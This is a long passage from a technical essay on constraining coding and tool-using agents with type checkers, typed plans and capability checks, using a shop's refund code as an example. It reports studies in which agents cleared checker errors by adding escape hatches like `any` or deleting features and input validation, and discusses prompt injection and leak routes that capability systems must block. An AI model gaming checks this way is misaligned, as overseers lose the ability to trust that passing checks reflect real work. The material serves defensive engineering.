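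A team with an old, partly typed codebase can reduce the distraction by hiding errors that predate the agent's work. The speaker in the PyCon DE talk recommends this so that the agent sees only the errors it introduced. The `refund` loop could do this by comparing the errors before and after each edit.

### The case against types

Some programmers think this effort solves the wrong problem. The essay *Types Are for Humans* argues that people need type checkers because they forget what a variable contains, whereas a model can keep a whole file in view. It says an agent's real mistakes are misread requests, unknown edge cases and wrong assumptions about other systems, which people correct through conversation. It also argues that types use tokens and complicate code, and that code an agent can rewrite in seconds needs little protection. It recommends simple languages such as JavaScript and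 Python for people who work alone with an agent.

Its list of real mistakes is largely right, judging by Bun's regressions and the survey of bugs. But it is wrong to claim that models don't make the errors a compiler catches. The agents that rewrote Bun used one of the strongest models of mid-2026 and still left thousands of compiler errors, as did those that rewrote Copilot's runtime. A model may well get every type right in one file, but a large change involves hundreds. Both projects were translations into a strict language, though, and an agent making a small edit to familiar code would make far fewer such errors.

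The argument that code is now easy to rewrite also supports using types. Each time an agent replaces the body of `refund`, the type checker can confirm that the new version still fits the rest of the shop's code. The essay makes an exception for large teams, long-lived codebases and safety-critical systems, and a shop's refund code will probably stay in use after several agents have been replaced.

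A better objection is that good tests make the type checker redundant, at least for strong models. Krishnamurthi and Flatt's experiment offers some support, since replacing failed tests with detailed type errors helped the small model Qwen much more than the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5. If the trend continues, type errors will add very little to what a strong model can learn from tests.

But the researchers had made sure that every fault caused at least five tests to fail. An agent writing a new function seldom has such a complete set of tests, and if it writes them itself, it can put the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the code. If no test looks up a missing order, the tests will pass whether or not the code handles one, whereas a type checker always requires the code to handle that case when the type is `Option[Order]`. Matsakis describes agents' programs that did well on the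 first few tests and then failed the next one in a way that was hard even to imagine, because the agent had misunderstood the logic.

Code that compiles can still be wrong. All 19 of Bun's regressions compiled, and so did the thousands of Rust programs in Nogueira and colleagues' study that failed while running. These failures make it hard to defend a claim Greg Brockman of OpenAI made in January 2026, that Rust is perfect for agents "given that if it compiles it's ~correct". Matsakis, who quotes Brockman, sees some truth in the claim.

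Better models will probably make fewer type errors, so each check will catch less. A check will still take only seconds, so it will be worth running on any code the team intends to keep. A team can get more from its type checker by looking at the bugs that reach customers and asking whether a better type would have prevented them. For example, separate types for the two accounts in `transfer` would take a few minutes to write, and the checker would then catch any agent that swapped them.

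## Keeping the type checks switched on

Better types help only while the type checker enforces them. When the checker reports an error, an agent can correct the code or weaken the check, and the checker prints "no errors" either way. A passed check is therefore good evidence only if the edit left the checks as strict as before.

### Escape hatches in everyday languages

An escape hatch is a language feature or setting that tells the type checker to skip a check. These are the common ones in three languages:

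| Language | Escape hatch | What the checker no longer checks |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | The type `any` | Anything the program does with that value |
| TypeScript | A type assertion, written `as` | Whether the value really has the stated type |
| TypeScript | `!` after an expression | Whether the value could be missing |
| TypeScript | The comments `@ts-ignore` and `@ts-expect-error` | The next line |
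| TypeScript | Turning off `strict` in the settings | Missing values, parameters without types and more, across the project |
| Python | `Any`, `cast` and the comment `# type: ignore` | Much the same as `any`, `as` and `@ts-ignore` |
| Rust | `unsafe` | A few rules about memory, inside the marked code |

`any` is the broadest of these, and it spreads. Flow's documentation, for another JavaScript type checker, warns that the result of an operation on an `any` value can itself become `any`, so one `any` may switch off checks on lines that don't contain the word. TypeScript doesn't check assertions at run time either, as its *Everyday Types* explains, so a wrong assertion causes no error where it's written, and the program fails later, somewhere else.

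Rust's escape hatch, `unsafe`, is narrower. *MISRust* (2026) stresses that it leaves most checks on and permits only a few extra operations, such as following a raw pointer. Programmers must also mark the code with the keyword, which makes it easy to find. A mistake in the marked code can still cause problems elsewhere. *Tock* (Schuermann, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an operating system kernel written in Rust that runs on tens of millions of computers. An early version let an application share the same memory with the kernel twice, which gave a driver two writable references to it. Rust's compiler assumes that this never happens, even in ordinary safe code.

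Languages have escape hatches partly because type checkers reject some correct programs. `any` also lets a team move a JavaScript codebase to TypeScript a piece at a time. TypeScript's *Any* gives a third reason, data from outside the program, whose type the compiler can't know. TypeScript now has a safer type for such data, `unknown`. The compiler won't let code use an `unknown` value until the code has tested what the value is.

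### How often agents use them

Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026) counted type features in TypeScript pull requests for *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*. They started with 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and 5,080 from people, all in the public AIDev dataset. A program that searched for type-related words and syntax narrowed these to 1,083 from agents and 655 from people. Two GPT-4o agents then picked out the pull requests that actually changed types, with one classifying each pull request and the other checking the decision.

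| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests studied | 545 | 269 |
| Average additions of `any` | 2.16 | 0.24 |
| Average number of different advanced type features | 5.50 to 6.74, depending on the agent | 2.66 |
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |

Agents added nine times as many `any` types per pull request as people did, and they also used assertions and `!` more. But they used every advanced type feature more, including the harmless ones, which suggests that their pull requests simply contained more type code. Lee and colleagues don't report adjusting for the size of the pull requests.

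The number of `any` types added also varied widely between pull requests. The researchers report a difference of 0.32 standard deviations between the groups, so one standard deviation is (2.16 − 0.24) / 0.32 = 6 additions, nearly three times the agents' average. A minority of pull requests with very many `any` types must account for much of the gap. Among the agents, GitHub Copilot removed more `any` types than it added, while Cursor added about two and a half for each one it removed.

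Agents' pull requests were accepted 1.8 times as often as people's, but this doesn't show that reviewers tolerate the escape hatches. The ratio counts all pull requests, and 72.1% of the human ones were neither accepted nor rejected, compared with 11.6% of the agents'. Among those that got a decision, about 91% of people's pull requests were accepted, compared with about 52% of the agents'. Lee and colleagues also point out that the two groups may have worked on different tasks.

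They conclude that agents put successful compilation ahead of sound types. That may well be true, but counts from finished pull requests can't show why an agent wrote `any`, or whether its user had asked for a quick draft. The study didn't follow the code afterwards, so it doesn't show that the extra `any` types caused bugs. The data is from October 2025 or earlier, so the agents studied are old.

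Results from Rust point the other way. *AdaTrans* (2026), which tests a system that uses a language model to translate C programs into Rust, found `unsafe` blocks in only 1.19% of its successful translations. The paper attributes the low rate to its repair method, but a plain model without it had almost the same rate, 1.05%. Perhaps models use escape hatches less often when the language makes them conspicuous.

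There is better evidence that agents will satisfy a checker in ways nobody wanted. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests and had agents repair them, using reports from a checker that Wynter's own company sells. An example is a database module that imports part of the website. The agents often cleared the report by deleting the new file that contained the violation, along with the feature it provided. Each model made 125 attempts:

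| Model | Removed the feature | Removed it when the checker also reported deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 | 0 |

These were architectural rules, not type errors, but an agent can satisfy a type checker by deletion just as easily, since deleted code has no errors. The deletion check also missed 21 Python repairs across the study where the agent kept the file and removed only the input validation that the pull request had added.

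### Comparing the compiled code before and after

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) shows how a team can let agents suppress errors and still keep control. Pohle had agents add types to old JavaScript code that had none. Since compiled TypeScript contains no types, an edit that only adds them should leave the compiled program unchanged. After every edit, Pohle's tool compiles the new version, compares it with the compiled original and alerts the agent to any difference. This protects the program's behaviour even when the program has no tests.

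When an agent can't remove a type error without changing what the program does, it adds a `@ts-expect-error` comment. If the code looks like a real bug, the comment marks it for a person to review. If the code works but TypeScript can't describe it, the comment gives a neutral explanation.

Pohle ran the tool on two company codebases with 81,000 lines between them. It cleared all 633 initial type errors in 20 minutes for $25, a job that had previously taken an experienced developer a full working day. However, the agents left 409 suppressions behind. Pohle judged 383 of them necessary and 26 avoidable, for instance because the agent had suppressed an error everywhere it appeared instead of fixing its single source. The codebases were still not clean, but the developers got a working type checker and a list of places to look at, which is a good result for the price.

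The results cover only the first of three planned phases, with TypeScript's stricter checks still off. Comparing compiled code detects changes in behaviour but misses weakened types. An edit that replaced every type with `any` would compile to the same JavaScript, so a team needs other safeguards against such edits.

### Four safeguards on one refund edit

Suppose the shop's website uses TypeScript, and its refund form sends the order number and the amount as text. An agent has to write the function that receives the form and pays the customer. The payment library's type declarations are out of date and ask for text where the library actually takes a number. The agent proposes:

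```typescript
function requestRefund(form: RefundForm): Receipt {
  const order = findOrder(form.orderId)!;
  const receipt = refund(order, { cents: form.cents as any });
  payOut(receipt.refunded.cents as any);
  return receipt;
}
```

The type checker accepts this code, but a mistyped order number will crash the program. The amount also stays text, so JavaScript will join amounts together instead of adding them.

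The first safeguard, on which the others depend, is strict settings that the agent cannot edit. If the check for missing values had been off, the agent wouldn't have needed the `!`, and a reviewer would have had nothing to notice in the code. TypeScript has had strict checking on by default since version 6.0, but a project can still turn it off in `tsconfig.json`, as Microsoft explains in its release notes. The automated check should read that file from the main branch, not the pull request. Some languages can also ban escape hatches outright. Tock's developers have the Rust compiler reject `unsafe` in all driver code, and Scala has an experimental safe mode that forbids the language's escape hatches.

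The second safeguard is a count of escape hatches that may not rise. If nₖ is the number of hatches of kind k, the check passes an edit only if

nₖ(after) ≤ nₖ(before) for every kind k

The harness counts each kind separately so that removing an old comment doesn't make room for a new `any`. The proposal above adds two uses of `any` and one `!`, so the harness sends it back. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) describes a simple version, a tool that agents run after their edits to count the word `unsafe` in each file. Searching for a word works less well in TypeScript, where "any" turns up in ordinary comments and the type spreads to lines that don't mention it. Counting the expressions whose type is `any` works better, and Flow's coverage command can find them in JavaScript. Given Wynter's results, the same check should also report deleted files and tests.

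The agent tries again:

```typescript
function requestRefund(form: RefundForm): Receipt | undefined {
  const order = findOrder(form.orderId);
  const cents = Number(form.cents);
  if (!order || !Number.isInteger(cents) || cents <= 0) return undefined;
  const receipt = refund(order, { cents });
  // @ts-expect-error Library's types wrongly ask for text. Remove after upgrade.
  payOut(receipt.refunded.cents);
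  return receipt;
}
```

This version handles a missing order and refuses amounts that are negative or not numbers. One escape hatch remains, and the third safeguard requires a written reason for it. The count has still risen by one, so a person has to read the reason and decide whether to allow the exception. This review is needed because an agent can write a plausible reason that is false. Here the person can check the reason by looking up what the library accepts.

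The choice of comment used to suppress an error matters too. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 3.9* (2020) introduced `@ts-expect-error`, which causes an error once the line below it is correct. When the library's developers fix their types, that error will show the shop that the comment can be deleted. The older `@ts-ignore` would stay unnoticed and, as typescript-eslint's *prefer-ts-expect-error* warns, hide any new error on that line. Both comments suppress every error on the line, so the line should be short. Similarly, the Java agent in *CodeCureAgent* (2025) suppresses a warning only after classifying it as false, and prefers to suppress it for one line rather than a whole class.

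The fourth safeguard is separate approval of changes to shared types. The agent could have avoided the first error by letting an Amount hold either a number or text. That would not have raised the count of escape hatches, but it would have weakened the checks wherever the shop handles money. The second proposal also changes an agreed type, since `requestRefund` may now return nothing, so it should go to a person as its own small pull request. The rule should say that a person must approve such changes, because Copilot's code review has been able to approve pull requests since September 2026, according to a GitHub notice cited in *Who Approved This?* (2026).

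### Exceptions and the cost of strictness

Some uses of escape hatches are legitimate, which is a reason not to ban them completely. A test may pass the wrong type on purpose to confirm that the program rejects it. A codebase halfway through a move to TypeScript needs `any` where its old and new parts meet. Tock's kernel has to access hardware that isn't bound by Rust's rules. An agent with no permitted way to make an exception might delete the code or write something convoluted, which would be worse than an exception with a comment explaining it.

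Tock is also the best long-term example of the effort strictness takes. Its kernel has grown greatly over ten years while the amount of `unsafe` code has stayed steady, but Schuermann and colleagues say this takes continuous maintenance. In the parts of the kernel that allow `unsafe`, developers kept finding new uses for it, and some of these are now hard to understand or remove. They add that tight deadlines make using `unsafe` more tempting. In hindsight, they advise providing more safe building blocks so that contributors need `unsafe` less.

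Waiting for the type checker is becoming a smaller part of the expense of using it. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) reports that most full builds run 8 to 12 times faster, and that type checking in Slack's automated checks fell from about 7.5 minutes to 1.25. The agent's extra work is a larger expense. In Wynter's experiment, the deletion check raised the average cost of a change by 13% to 42%, because agents had to rewrite code they would otherwise have deleted. Even so, the most expensive set-up cost $1.73 per change, far less than paying a developer to restore a missing feature.

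Strict settings are hardest to adopt in old code. Turning them on all at once can produce hundreds of errors unrelated to the task, the kind of distraction that Pyrefly's developers saw in poorly typed code. A team can hide the old errors from the agent, and it can also tighten the settings in stages, as Pohle plans to do. Even that is probably too much trouble for a prototype that nobody will keep, but it seems clearly worthwhile for code that pays out money. But TypeScript is unsound even without a single `any`, as O'Reilly's *Unsoundness and the any Type* warns, so the refund form would still need its run-time test of the amount.

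## Checking an agent's plan before it runs

An edit to the shop's code has no effect until somebody merges it. But an agent can also act directly, for example by reading a complaint, looking up the order and refunding the customer, and then there is no pull request in which to catch a mistake before it takes effect. If the agent first writes its intended actions as a typed program, a type checker can check that program before any of it runs. This wouldn't work with the prose plans that Felder and colleagues studied, because a compiler can't read them.

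### Separate tool calls and whole plans

Suppose a refund takes three actions: lower the day's refund budget, pay the customer, and report the remaining budget to the program that asked for the refund. With ordinary tool calling, the harness checks and runs each request before the model writes the next one. If the third request is wrong, the harness has already lowered the budget and paid the customer.

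A program containing all three actions exists in full before the first one runs. The compiler can check every call, confirm that the value one action returns fits the next, and confirm that the final result has the type the caller needs. A type error anywhere prevents the whole plan from running. But the model has to write the later steps before it has seen the results of the earlier ones, which is awkward if the right refund depends on what the complaint says.

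### How LACUNA runs a plan

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, describe a system, released in May 2026, that checks plans this way in Scala 3. A programmer writes `agent[T](task)`, where the task is a request in plain English and T is the type of result the program needs. The call is a typed hole like those in Hazel, except that the model fills it while the program is running. The compiler can often infer T, as it does here:

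```scala
var budget = 10000  // cents set aside for refunds today
val left: Int = agent("Refund 2000 cents on this order and return the remaining budget")
```

When the program reaches the second line, four things happen:

1. LACUNA sends the model the task, the expected type Int, the surrounding source code with a placeholder where the call stands, and a list of the available variables with their types. A standing instruction tells the model to reply with a Scala expression.
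2. The model writes the code. It can use loops, conditions and any function that a programmer could call at that point, so giving the agent a tool just means having a function such as `pay` in scope.
3. LACUNA puts the code where the placeholder was and runs the Scala compiler on the result, with the same settings as for the rest of the program.
4. If the compiler accepts the code, LACUNA loads it into the running program and executes it. If not, LACUNA sends the errors to the model and asks again, up to a set number of retries.

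Suppose the model writes this:

```scala
budget -= 2000
pay(refund(order, Amount(2000)))
"Budget left: " + budget
```

The last line produces text, but the caller needs a whole number. The compiler reports a String where it required an Int, so none of the three lines runs. The budget is still 10,000 cents and the customer has received nothing. The model then changes the last line to `budget`, the compiler accepts the new version, and the shop pays once.

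In Zhao and colleagues' example, the model's code would subtract 50 from a balance of 100 before reaching a similar error. They use Python's `exec` as a contrast. It runs text as code without checking types first, so the subtraction would take effect before the error appeared. In the shop's case, the payment would have gone out too, and an agent that simply tried again would pay the customer twice.

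If the model runs out of retries, the call fails with an exception that contains the last compiler errors. The call should fail if the task needs something the program doesn't offer, such as a network connection. A variant, `agentSafe`, returns the errors as an ordinary value, so the shop's program could pass the request to a person instead of crashing.

### Nested calls and the depth limit

The model's code can itself contain agent calls, so the agent doesn't have to decide everything in advance. For a complaint, it might write:

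```scala
val complaint = readMessage(order.id)
val amount: Amount = agent("Choose a fair refund for this complaint: " + complaint)
pay(refund(order, amount))
```

The model writes code for the inner call only after the program has read the complaint. The prompt for that call includes the surrounding lines, so the model has more information than it had at first. The compiler checks the new code against the type Amount. An agent can also work step by step, as in an ordinary agent loop. Each piece of code then ends with another call for the same type of result, until one piece returns a result of that type.

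Types don't limit how deep calls can go, and from the outside a hard task can look the same as an endless chain of calls. LACUNA therefore counts the depth and makes a call fail when it reaches a limit, which the user can set. One experiment used a limit of 128. A limit that is too low can cut off a long but legitimate task.

Nesting also limits the all-or-nothing guarantee to each piece of code, rather than the whole task. If the model's code paid the customer first and then made an inner call that ran out of retries, the payment would already have gone through. It is safer to make the decisions first and leave irreversible actions until the end, but the type checker doesn't enforce that order.

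*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found no study that could guarantee in advance the safety of plans that agents assemble as they go. It suggests verifying a template once and checking that each new plan fits it. For the shop, the template could fix the sequence of looking up the order, choosing an amount and paying, and the agent would supply only the amount.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) proves a guarantee for ELBA, a Haskell system with much the same design as LACUNA. If a language's type system ensures some property for every well-typed program, such as never writing to a file, the property also holds for programs with agent calls, provided that every piece of generated code passes the type checker before it runs. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that asks the model for code, checks it and runs it.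 The resulting ordinary program performs exactly the same actions, so the original guarantee applies to it. Induction on the depth of the calls covers nested calls. People can therefore know some limits the plan will stay within, even though nobody can read the whole plan beforehand.

An earlier system called CaMeL instead has the model write the entire plan before it reads any data. Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on 21 office-chat tasks, using four models. With security policies off and no attacks, ELBA completed 64 of 84 runs and CaMeL completed 61. When outsiders had planted instructions in the data, ELBA completed 81% and CaMeL 69%. But ELBA took about three times as long, mainly because it called the model again as data came in. For a short, predictable task, writing the whole plan first is probably good enough.

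### What LACUNA's experiments found

Zhao and colleagues first tested LACUNA's checks without a model. They wrote about 400 cases that each combined part of a program with a piece of code to insert. Some insertions were correct, and others contained mistakes that agents commonly make. LACUNA ran all the correct code and rejected all the faulty code. This is good evidence that the checks work, but the tests didn't measure how well models can use LACUNA.

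The researchers then tested LACUNA on BrowseComp-Plus, 830 hard research questions about a fixed collection of roughly 100,000 documents. The agent had one function to search and another to open a document. It answered 27.1% of the questions correctly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 26.2% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 9.2% with GPT-5.4 mini. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that DeepSeek wrote, and two-thirds of the questions needed no retry. The researchers conclude that type checking did not reduce accuracy, but the experiment can't show this because they didn't run the same agent without the checks.

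The third experiment is closer to the shop's situation. τ²-bench simulates customer-service conversations in which the agent talks to a customer and uses tools to change records. The researchers compared LACUNA with the benchmark's own agent, which uses ordinary tool calling. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Tasks | DeepSeek, tool calling | DeepSeek, LACUNA | Gemini, tool calling | Gemini, LACUNA |
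|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.9 | 58.8 | 52.6 | 43.9 |
| Airline | 75.5 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 38.0 |
| Telecom | 100.0 | 88.6 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Telecom workflow | 95.4 | 83.3 | 21.1 | 24.6 |
| All 392 tasks | 90.0 | 76.0 | 33.2 | 29.1 |

With the same DeepSeek model, LACUNA solved 14 percentage points fewer tasks than the baseline agent and failed more than twice as often, so the paper's abstract is wrong to call LACUNA's 76.0% "on par with the baseline agent". In retail, the area most like the shop's refunds, the gap was 22 points. With Gemini, the overall gap was only about 4 points, but both systems did badly.

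How often the compiler rejected a model's code varied enormously:

| Model and task | Code rejected |
|---|---|
| Gemini, retail | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek, research questions | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek, retail | 22.4% |
| Gemini, telecom | 89% |

Zhao and colleagues explain that code for a conversation is harder to write because it has to combine tool results, earlier messages and company policy. They also suspect that models were trained on less Scala than Python. Both models they tested were small and ran with reasoning turned off. Stronger models have much less trouble with types. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of ELBA, four models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.13 retries per run. Only seven of 2,688 runs reached the retry limit.

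Better coding may not close the whole gap, though. The compiler accepted nearly all of Gemini's retail code, yet Gemini solved fewer retail tasks with LACUNA than with tool calling. Unlike the benchmark's agent, LACUNA has the model write programs instead of single calls and has the compiler check them. The experiment can't show how much of the loss came from each change. A shop that now uses tool calling should test both on its own requests before switching.

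### Pact and plans with proofs

In LACUNA, the programmer usually fixes the type of the result before the model writes anything. Pact, a small language for agents' plans presented in 2026, also lets the model create types during the task. For example, if a supplier sent the shop a refund form in an unfamiliar format, the model could write a type for it, and later steps would have to treat the form's data accordingly. Pact checks each new type, plan or policy against the surrounding program as soon as the model produces it, a process called gradual validation. If the check fails, a recovery mechanism lets the task continue instead of starting again. Pact's designers report that this cut the tokens the model wrote by nearly two-thirds and halved the running time, compared with versions that used assertions (tests that run as part of the code). A question to a person is also a typed step in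 Pact, so a plan can include a request for approval.

In *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*, Meijer (2026) proposes a stricter check that requires the agent to supply a proof that its plan is safe. Meijer uses Lean to give an ordinary agent roughly the type Question → IO Answer, which means that it has to act on the world to produce its answer. In the proposed design, the agent only writes a plan and a proof, and another program checks the proof and then carries out the plan.

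The agent returns its plan as a data structure that represents each step, much like a syntax tree. A checker can go through the steps and confirm, for instance, that private data never reaches an outside address. The checker couldn't do this if the plan were a value of type `IO Answer`, because Lean lets a program run such a value but not look inside it.

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof about it. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it is hard. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which applies the technique to commitments that agents make, points out that an accepted proof establishes its conclusion no matter how it was found. The shop could therefore accept a proof from a model it doesn't trust.

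A proof can cover more than LACUNA's type check, which ensures that `pay` gets a Receipt. For example, a proof could show that a plan never pays out more than the budget. But somebody first has to state that rule in logic, and Meijer concedes that nobody can do this for a vague requirement such as a "safe" answer. There are also few results so far. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer expects planning in code to improve a model's reasoning but notes that nobody has formally measured the effect. Nada Amin of Harvard and others have published an open-source implementation.

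### Where a person can approve a typed plan

One way to keep a person in control is to ask for permission before every tool call. Meijer compares this to cookie banners and expects people to start clicking "Allow" without reading. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, one of whom described already doing this: "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Approving a whole plan takes only one decision. However, six of the ten skimmed or rushed their plans, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, so the plan needs to be short.

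The shop's functions make a short plan possible. `refund` only computes a receipt, while `pay` sends the money, so the program can ask the agent for receipts and leave the payments to its own code:

```scala
val plan: List[Receipt] = agent("Prepare the refunds requested in today's messages")
if approved(plan) then plan.foreach(pay)
```

Here `approved` shows the list to an employee, who reads a few order numbers and amounts instead of a program. The programmer also has to keep `pay` out of scope on the first line, so the agent can't send money while it prepares the list.

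Some plans contain branches or loops and won't fit in a list. For these, Meijer suggests generating a plain-language explanation from the same data structure the computer will execute, with every tool call marked. This is safer than asking the model to describe its plan, because the model might leave something out.

LACUNA has no natural place for a person to review a plan, because its basic operation both compiles the code and runs it. A team would have to separate compiling from running and ask for approval in between. An inner call would need another approval, because its code doesn't exist yet when the person reads the outer plan. But if the inner call can only return an Amount and has no access to `pay`, the person could reasonably approve just the outer plan, provided it sets a maximum amount.

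### What can go wrong after the check

A plan that is correct when the compiler accepts it can become wrong a second later. For example, a plan may confirm that 2,000 cents of a payment can still be refunded and then refund them, but another agent may refund the same order between those two steps.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested 16 kinds of operation on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. They deliberately changed the data between the check and the action. Checking before writing led to unsafe results in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as not checking. Because the experiment forced the worst case, the figure doesn't show how often such collisions happen in practice.

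The better method is to have the database test the condition in the same step as the change, for example "record this refund only if at least 2,000 cents remain". In trials, such conditions prevented every unsafe change they were written to cover and never blocked an action because of a harmless change. A simpler rule, which blocks the action if the record has changed at all, was just as safe in those trials but blocked the action after 80% of the harmless changes. The conditions missed all five extra hazards they were not written to cover.

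An accepted plan can also fail partway through. If the payment service doesn't reply in time, the payment may have gone through, may still be in progress, or may never happen. Paying again could refund the customer twice, and giving up could leave them without a refund. Many services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise and ignore a repeated request, but keys can expire. Looking up the payment isn't always conclusive either, because the service can show no payment while the first request is still in progress.

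*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner built for these situations. The planner tracks everything that could have happened given the evidence so far and excludes any action that would break a safety rule in any of those cases. It then recommends whether to look for more evidence, wait, retry, undo a step or hand the task to a person. In 58 paired tests on simulated services, two models reached a confirmed safe completion 30 times with the planner's advice and nine times with the evidence alone. Even with the advice, almost half the tests had no confirmed safe completion, so the shop would still need an employee to deal with uncertain payments.

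*Cordon* (2026) extends the all-or-nothing idea from compiling to running. It treats a whole task as a transaction, keeps local changes reversible, and holds back outside actions until the task passes a final validation. If the task fails before then, the shop can discard everything. Once the system releases a payment, the shop would have to charge the customer to get the money back.

A check can also miss harm that the stated goal doesn't rule out. In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent to delete the files foo.txt and bar.txt, and the agent's plan deletes every text file. If the stated goal is only that those two files no longer exist, the plan provably meets it. The goal also has to state that all other files stay as they were, which logicians call a frame condition. Likewise, a plan that refunds every order in the shop meets the goal "orders A17 and A18 have refunds".

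LACUNA's type check requires even less than this. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a well-typed plan will run on the first attempt even if it pays the wrong customer.

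## Limiting which files, data and actions agent-written code can reach

An ordinary type describes the shape of a result but not the authority of the code that produces it, meaning what that code can do to the outside world along the way. Suppose the shop's program asks an agent for a Receipt and the agent writes this:

```scala
val receipt: Receipt =
  Files.copy(customerList, publicPage)
  refund(order, Amount(2000))
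```

The compiler accepts the code because the last line has type Receipt, even though the line above it publishes the shop's customer list. The agent may have written that line without malice, because it misunderstood where a backup belongs or followed instructions that somebody hid in a complaint, an attack called prompt injection. Keeping `pay` out of scope stops the agent from calling it, but any Scala program can use `Files` because it comes with Java.

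### Capabilities and capture sets

A capability is an unforgeable program value that code must hold to perform a given effect. For example, the shop could create a value called `mailer` and make it the only way to send email. Code that never receives `mailer` can't send email.

Handing out capabilities carefully isn't quite enough, because a function can carry one inside it. If a function called `notify` uses `mailer`, anyone who receives `notify` can send email, and the ordinary type `String => Unit` doesn't reveal this. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, adds the missing information. It gives each type a capture set, which lists the capabilities that a value of that type may use:

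| Type | What the function may use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | No capabilities, so the function is pure |
| `String ->{mailer} Unit` | Only `mailer` |
| `String => Unit` | Any capability |

The compiler works out a function's capture set from its body. T^C denotes a value of type T with capture set C. A T^C can be used where the code requires a T^D only if every capability in C is also in D or derives from one in D, as a file derives from the file system it came from. A pure function has an empty capture set, so it can be used wherever the code requires a function of its type, but a function that uses `mailer` can't be used where the code requires a pure one.

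The shop could now require a `refund` of type `(Order, Amount) -> Receipt`. If an agent's version also emailed the customer list, its type would be `(Order, Amount) ->{mailer} Receipt` and the compiler would reject it. The compiler would also reject the current `refund`, because it calls `alreadyRefunded`, which has to look up earlier refunds. The type of `refund` should instead be `(Order, Amount) ->{refundLog} Receipt`. A reviewer can see from this type that the function may use the refund log and nothing else outside the program.

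### Why the compiler rejects a leak

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses capture checking. An agent sends TACIT short pieces of Scala code through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving agents tools. TACIT compiles each piece and runs it only if it passes the compiler's checks. The code can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library, whose functions require capabilities.

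The design treats the model behind the agent as a possible attacker, which also covers a shop that doesn't want a cloud provider to see its customers' data. When code reads a file from a folder that the shop has marked as classified, it gets the contents inside a container called Classified. The container's main function is `map`:

```scala
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
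```

`map` applies a function to the contents and puts the result in a new container. The thin arrow means that it accepts only pure functions. Now suppose the agent tries to copy a customer's data into a public file:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  val out = access("/shop/public/notes.txt")
  val customer = readClassified("/shop/customers/A17.txt")
  customer.map(text => out.write(text))
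}
```

The compiler rejects the line with `map` as follows:

1. `customer` has type `Classified[String]`, so `map` requires a function of type `String -> U`, whose capture set is {}.
2. The agent's function uses `out`, so its type is `String ->{out} Unit`.
3. The set {out} doesn't fit within {}, so the compiler reports that `out` "cannot flow into capture set {}".

None of the code runs, so no file changes. The check doesn't depend on identifying customer data or the agent's intent. It would reject even a function that wrote only the word "done" to the file.

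TACIT also blocks the more obvious workarounds. Printing and opening the file system each require a capability, so the agent can't do either inside `map`. If the agent prints the container itself, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the employee at the terminal sees the real contents through a separate channel. The compiler accepts `customer.map(text => text.length)`, but the length also stays in a container.

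The agent can still use the data by passing the container to another model that the shop runs itself and trusts. That model's answer also comes back in a container. For example, the agent could have a complaint summarised for an employee without its own model reading the complaint. Instructions hidden in the complaint wouldn't reach the model that writes the code, though they could still distort the summary.

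Capabilities in TACIT also expire. The file system capability is valid only inside the braces after `requestFileSystem`, and the compiler rejects attempts to take it outside:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/shop/reports") {
  val report = access("/shop/reports/today.txt")
  () => report.read()
}
```

This code returns a function that would read the report later. The function's capture set must include `report`, which doesn't exist outside the braces, so `later` has no valid type.

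The library has similar functions for running programs and contacting websites. In Odersky and colleagues' published examples, however, the agent itself names the folder, programs or websites. A team that distrusts its agent should therefore have the library check these requests against the team's own list. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the project's newer documentation, describes a coding agent built on TACIT that denies permissions by default and lets the user grant them temporarily or for one session.

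### Safe mode

An agent could get around these protections if it could make the compiler drop a capture set. Ordinary Scala allows this in several ways, such as through an unchecked type cast. TACIT therefore relies on safe mode, a restricted form of Scala that forbids such workarounds. According to Scala's *Safe Mode*, code in this mode can't use unchecked casts, unchecked pattern matches, annotations that switch off checks, the library of unsafe capture features, or reflection, which lets a program inspect and call code by name while it runs. Capture checking must be on and must track changes to stored values. The code can use global library objects only if they are safe themselves.

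Some useful libraries need unsafe features internally. A programmer can mark such a library `@assumeSafe`, which lets agents use it even though the compiler hasn't checked it. The example in Scala's documentation is a function that shows the user an email and sends it only after the user confirms. An agent could call this function but not the ordinary mail library behind it. The shop could wrap `pay` in the same way.

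Safe mode doesn't forbid exceptions, the errors that stop a program, because too many ordinary operations can cause one. An agent could therefore leak a customer's address by putting it into an error message and then causing the error. TACIT handles this while the program runs by turning exceptions into ordinary values that can stay inside a Classified container.

### How agents performed with TACIT

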